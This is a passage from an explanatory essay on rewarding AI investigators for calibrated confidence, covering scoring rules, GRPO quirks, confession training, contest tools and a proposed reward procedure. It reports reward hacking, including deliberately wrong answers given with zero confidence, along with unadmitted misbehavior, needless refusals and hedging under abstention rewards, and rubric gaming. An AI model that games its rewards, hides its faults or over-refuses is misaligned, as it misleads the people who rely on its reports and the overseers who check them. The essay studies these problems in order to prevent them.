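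In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested such instructions on four leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. The models abstained more often at higher thresholds, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so answering "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

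### Rewarding accurate confidence

A threshold only makes a model answer or abstain, but a report also needs probabilities, which developers can reward directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason about a question, answer it and state a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward was

correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence costs 0.81.

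The squared term is the Brier penalty, a proper scoring rule. If it were the whole reward, a model could get a perfect score by giving absurd answers with zero confidence. Adding correctness fixes this. A model that has probability p of being right, and reports it honestly, expects

p − p(1 − p) = p²

which rises with p. The best strategy is therefore to give the most probable answer and be honest about how probable it is.

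If the Brier penalty is weighted too heavily against the reward for correctness, a model can score better by answering wrongly on purpose. For example, if developers triple the penalty to improve calibration, a model with a 20% chance of answering correctly expects 0.2 − 3 × 0.16 = −0.28 for an honest attempt, but 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). They prove that the Brier penalty is safe only if its weight is no more than 1, and they observed hacking on practical datasets under unsafe rewards. An investigator trained under such a reward could learn to name a suspect it knows is wrong, with 0% confidence, in every hard case.

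Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with evidence missing. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other sets, including trivia, mathematics and science. The calibration gap in the table is the average difference between stated confidence and accuracy, in percentage points:

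| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA gap | Accuracy on six other sets | Gap on six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated the gap between confidence and accuracy on familiar questions. A second model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. Its gap was 10 points on mathematics and 25 on other subjects, compared with 26 and 49 under the usual reward.

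Calibration training halved the gap on unfamiliar questions but left it above 20 points. The model was also sometimes highly confident in several contradictory answers. An investigator with this fault might be 70% sure that Norvane's staff changed the entries and, when asked again, 60% sure that an intruder did.

Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used a logarithmic reward of ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. It penalizes an error at 99% confidence about 6.6 times as heavily as one at 50%, compared with 3.9 times under the Brier penalty. Their model wrote its answer first, and training changed only the confidence it then stated. This removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, but it also prevents training from improving the answers. They report much better calibration on trivia, and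 the improvement extended to medical and commonsense questions. In a second experiment, the model rated each of several answers to one question, which is closer to what a report needs.

Later work has tried other ways of combining the two goals. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trains for each separately. The paper also shows that ordinary training does little for calibration. On a hard mathematics competition, a model's accuracy rose from 26% to 40%, but its calibration gap stayed above 50 points. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence expressed in a model's reasoning as well as the confidence attached to its answer.

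Developers can also choose whether a model errs toward overconfidence or underconfidence. Tan and colleagues designed rewards under which a model still does best by reporting its true confidence, but which penalize overconfidence more than equal underconfidence, or the reverse. Models trained on these rewards tended to err in the direction that was penalized less. A reward that penalizes overconfidence more would suit accusations, and the plain Brier penalty would suit findings, where too much doubt is as unhelpful as too little.

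### Why the threshold penalty failed in training

The penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests didn't work at first as a training reward. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used it to train a small model, varying the threshold t from question to question. The model abstained too often even when t was 0, and its error rate hardly depended on t. The researchers blamed noise from training on so many thresholds at once.

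*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more specific cause in how GRPO, the common training method Wu and colleagues had used, adjusts rewards. In GRPO, a model answers each question several times. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Suppose four of eight answers are right and four are wrong. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the rewards are 1 and −1, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the adjusted rewards are +1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are 1 and −9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the adjusted rewards are again +1 and −1, and the model gets the same training signal.

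Only groups with right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve the difference, and such groups were rare, so He and colleagues dropped the division. Large penalties then dominated training and made it unstable, so the researchers gradually scaled down the rewards at high thresholds during training.

A single model could now follow the threshold in its instructions. As the threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a 4-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on 19% of questions to abstaining on 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%, still below the 90% requested. A larger model did better and almost always met its target when all the test questions were pooled. But on SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, it fell short by an average of 37 percentage points. Identifying an unknown culprit may be more like recalling an obscure fact than solving a mathematics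 problem, so developers should measure how a threshold works on accusations before they rely on it.

This result also means that adding a large penalty for false accusations to an existing training system may have little of the intended effect if the system divides by the standard deviation.

An effective penalty can push a model too far toward abstaining. If the model abstains on all eight attempts at a question, every attempt earns 0, so it learns nothing from that group about when to answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) covers this kind of collapse and how to repair it. *KARL* (2026) notes that explicitly rewarding abstention reduces made-up answers but causes needless refusals and lowers overall accuracy. In an investigation, a model with this problem would hedge every finding, writing "may have" even about the 41 changed entries.

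### Rewarding what a reader concludes

The rewards described so far apply to a number the model writes after its answer. In a long report, readers also form an impression from wording, order and omissions. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), by Neil Band and colleagues, rewards a model for text that helps a reader make calibrated forecasts. After reading the text, the reader gives probabilities for the answers to related questions, and the model's reward depends on how good those probabilities are.

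Band and colleagues trained the model with simulated readers, because human readers would be slow and expensive, and then tested it with people. People's forecasts were better calibrated when they read this model's text than when they read text from models trained for factual accuracy, and they were similarly or more accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific questions and, without further training, to biographies.

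This method could detect insinuation, which a claim-by-claim check would miss. In an earlier example, three true sentences together implied that Norvane had committed fraud, and a checker would pass each of them. A reader asked "Did Norvane falsify its figures?" would likely give a high probability, and if the evidence supported only a low one, the model would lose reward. But readers also bring their own beliefs, and a simulated reader that already suspects cement makers would penalize a fair report on one.

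Other researchers attach confidence to parts of a text. According to Tan and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model rate its confidence in every sentence and applied a logarithmic reward according to whether a judge considered the sentence correct. Wu and colleagues had theirs rate each step of a mathematical solution, but they could train only on whether the final answer was right. They tried two ways of turning the ratings into one number:

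- **Multiplying them.** Ten steps at 80% each give 11% for the whole solution. If the answer is usually wrong, 11% is a reasonable estimate, so training has little reason to correct the 80% ratings even when they are far too high.
- **Taking the lowest.** To give 11% for the whole solution, the model has to give 11% to at least one step, so training encourages it to find the weakest one.

Taking the lowest worked better for individual steps, reducing their calibration gap from 46 points to 26, which is still large. An investigator also needs to judge how confident to be in each step, because the weak step in the case against Norvane is the one linking the server to the person using it. But a correct final answer is a poor label for the steps of an investigation. A model can name the right culprit after misreading half the evidence, and this kind of training would teach it to be confident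 in the misreadings.

### Rubrics and admissions

Most long reports have no single right answer, so developers often train research agents with rubrics. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained DR Tulu, a small open model, with rubrics that changed during training to reflect what the model had newly found. It outperformed other open research agents on four tests of long reports, and matched or beat some commercial ones.

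A rubric can also teach a model to please the grader, for instance by adding the headings that one rater felt ODNI's scale rewarded. Developers can help prevent this by updating the rubric to counter such tricks. Once reports start to include a "Facts" heading, for example, developers could add an item that fails any report that puts "Norvane's server changed the entries on Norvane's orders" under that heading without a record of the orders.

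In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, also from 2025, OpenAI researchers separated the reward for admitting faults from the reward for the answer. After answering, a version of GPT-5 wrote an account of where it had failed to follow its instructions. The reward for this account depended only on its honesty, so admitting a fault did not reduce the model's reward. In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model misbehaved without admitting it in about 4% of cases on average. Training made the accounts only modestly more honest.

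An AI investigator could use such an account to list the accusations that go beyond its evidence. This would help most when the model has the information to recognize the fault, for example when it cited a file it never opened. A model that mistakes a rental record for proof of guilt would leave that error off the list.

### Safeguards that need no training

Developers who can't retrain a model can still change its instructions or the software around it, but instructions alone did little in Damani and colleagues' experiment. The model trained only for correctness had a calibration gap of 37 points, which fell to 34 when it was told to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence. The model trained with the calibration reward had a gap of 9 points even without such an analysis.

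Asking a model the same question twice works better. In the 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues, each model compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models and raised their scores at every stated penalty. Under ordinary marking it lowered their accuracy, which gives developers who compete on accuracy a reason not to use it. The method also can't catch an error that a model repeats, and the models that Qian misled with a planted sentence usually repeated their errors.

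Damani and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict whether the conventionally trained model's answers were right. The classifier's calibration gap was 7 points on HotpotQA but 24 on the other datasets, slightly worse than the calibration reward achieved. It also required running a second large model.

Software can go further and block a claim from being recorded. SANS Institute's *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026) describes a contest for AI agents that investigate computer break-ins, in which 90 incident responders ran 1,775 evaluations of 123 entries. The winner, Mulder, logs every tool that its agents run and rejects any finding that doesn't cite a real entry in the log.

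Mulder blocks made-up citations, but an agent can still cite a real record for a false claim. Its developer tested it on a practice case with 20 known facts and counted claims that the answer key contradicted. The median rate of these false positives was 10% with Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% with Kimi K3 and GLM-5. SANS Institute's statement that such protections had "effectively ruled out" fabrication is therefore too strong.

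Witness, another tool for these investigations, checks claims more strictly. Each claim has to specify a record, a field and a value, and a program rereads the record to check that the value matches. It would accept that the cloud company's customer was Norvane and reject a misspelled name. But no field in any of the records shows who sent the requests. This kind of check works well for findings, but an attribution usually has to combine several records, and the program can't judge whether the combination is convincing.

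Other entries had agents argue against their own conclusions. Protocol SIFT++, which came fifth, has a "Skeptic" that reruns the tools to try to refute each finding. The system later withdrew a claim about hidden malware that it had confirmed. TRUDI, which came second, received a briefing with planted clues. It searched for the clues, found nothing and rejected the briefing. An AI investigator should test a client's theory about Norvane the same way.

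The judges favored entries that documented their own mistakes. That is sensible in a contest, but rewarding this in training could teach a model to make easy mistakes and then withdraw them for credit. Developers would do better to reward the accuracy of the final report and use the withdrawals only as a record of how the model reached it.

Few of these results concern attribution. *find-evil*, by the entrant vinayvobbili, reports that an agent refused to invent a culprit on a computer that nobody had broken into. That is the right behavior, but this is the developer's own account of a single case, and abstaining is easy when there was no break-in. A harder test would be a real break-in with too little evidence to identify the intruder.

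### A proposed procedure

None of these studies trains a model to treat findings, attributions and intent claims differently. Wu and colleagues come closest, because their model rates each claim separately, but all the claims are steps in a mathematical solution. The procedure proposed below combines methods that researchers have mostly tested one at a time and on short questions, so developers would need to test the combination.

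1. **Split the report into single claims.** A separate model does this and includes what the wording implies, so "Norvane hid its emissions" becomes three claims, about what the company did, knew and wanted.
2. **Label each claim as a finding, an attribution or an intent claim.** If the label is in doubt, the claim gets the one with the stricter rule. The investigator shouldn't choose the labels, because it could avoid the penalty for a false accusation by calling the accusation a finding.
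3. **Attach the evidence.** Each claim lists its records and how well they support it. AgentDFIR, a tool for examining what AI agents did, has useful categories for this. It separates what a model reported doing from what a log shows it did and from what independent evidence confirms, and it has further labels for actions that the evidence contradicts or can't settle.
4. **Attach the alternatives.** Each attribution lists the possible culprits, with probabilities that add up to 100%. Each intent claim does the same for the possible explanations, such as a faulty script, negligence and deliberate falsification.
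5. **Reward each kind of claim by its own rule,** as in the table below.
6. **Test the summary on a reader.** A model that has seen only the opening summary estimates how likely it is that Norvane did it. If its estimate is well above the one in the body of the report, the investigator loses reward.

| Kind of claim | How to check it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Software reads the cited record again, and a grader handles what the software can't | Brier penalty for the stated probability, plus credit for each important finding the report includes |
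| Attribution | The known culprit, over many cases with similar evidence | Scoring rule for the probabilities of all suspects, plus 1 point for naming the right one, −9 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining |
| Intent claim | The known motive, in cases where the attribution is right | Scoring rule that is harsher on overconfidence, plus a deduction for leaving out a plausible innocent explanation |

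The rule for findings discourages hedging on every finding. A model that gives a true finding a probability of 50% receives a penalty of 0.25, while one that gives it 95% receives a penalty of 0.0025. Because the model earns credit for important findings, it can't avoid the penalty by leaving them out. Pairs of cases that differ in one piece of evidence test whether the model gives a firmer answer when the evidence is stronger.

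Developers should average the rewards within each kind of claim before combining them. If they averaged over all claims at once, a model could make up for a false accusation by adding dozens of trivial findings. For the same reason, only findings on a list drawn up for the case should earn credit.

The intent rule scores a conditional claim, such as "If Norvane made the changes, there is a 60% chance that it meant to escape a fine," so that an error about the culprit isn't counted twice. But the decision to publish should depend on the probability that Norvane both made the changes and meant to escape a fine, which is only 0.38.

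The reader test in step 6 compares the summary with the report's own estimate, so it needs no answer key and developers can use it even on real cases that nobody has solved. It can't detect an estimate that is wrong throughout the report, though, and the reader's prior suspicions could distort the result. Developers could reduce that distortion by having the reader estimate the probability before and after reading the summary.

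### Where the labels could come from

The other rewards require someone to know what happened, who did it or why. Resolved cases are the most realistic source of this information. Developers could use incidents in which a company confirmed its role, as OpenAI did with the wiki agents, or in which a court heard evidence from both sides. They should prefer cases resolved after the model's training data ends, because the data might identify the culprit in earlier ones.

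Labels from resolved cases repeat any mistakes made by the people who resolved them. For example, a model trained to blame Lazarus for Olympic Destroyer would learn to trust forged headers. Such mistakes can be hard to notice even in a simple check. Cyber Triage, which makes investigation software, describes contest entrants who compared an AI system's results with a reference file, although both had come from Cyber Triage's product. An error in the product would have appeared in both. A label should therefore rest on evidence that the investigator doesn't have, such as a later confession or a company's internal records.

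Constructed cases avoid this problem because the writer decides what happened. They also make it possible to include many innocent suspects and to match cases closely. But a model may learn the writer's habits. If guilty companies in the training stories always delete their logs, the model will treat any missing log as evidence of guilt. If the named company is usually guilty, the model will learn to accuse whoever the case is about. Developers can reduce this risk by using several writers and choosing the guilty party at random.

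Experts can mark whether the evidence in a file supports a claim, even when nobody knows whether the claim is true. That judgment is the only practical label for many old cases. But individual raters agreed poorly on ODNI's scale, so each accusation would need several experts. They should work without knowing which side the client favors, though any prejudice the experts share would still end up in the training data.

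Intent is the hardest to label from any of these sources. A log can show that an employee sent a request, but not whether the employee knew the figures were false. Resolved cases help less than they seem to, because courts infer intent from conduct, and people who confess may describe their motives in whatever way helps them most. Labeling intent is harder still for companies, because an employee, a manager and a director may each have known and wanted different things. Experts who label intent claims may also share the common bias toward seeing harmful side effects as deliberate.

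Developers could get better labels by having people act out the cases. They could tell one team to falsify its figures without getting caught, give another a faulty script without telling anyone, and let a third discover the fault and decide what to do. The messages and logs would then come from what people actually did rather than from a writer's idea of it. The developers would know what they had told the first two teams, and could ask members of the third to write down their reasons privately as they went along.

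Even so, actors in staged cases don't risk a fine or their jobs, so a model trained on them might do worse on real companies. Damani and colleagues' model was much less well calibrated on unfamiliar questions, and moving from staged cases to real ones could hurt calibration at least as much. Until someone has measured this effect, a person should approve each intent claim before publication. Valhuntir, another investigation tool, already enforces a similar rule for all findings. Its AI can't approve its own work, and a human examiner must enter a password to approve it. The examiner should see the competing explanations before the model's preferred one, because a vivid motive can seem more probable than it is, as it did to Tversky and Kahneman's students, and a person who reads it first may approve it for that reason.
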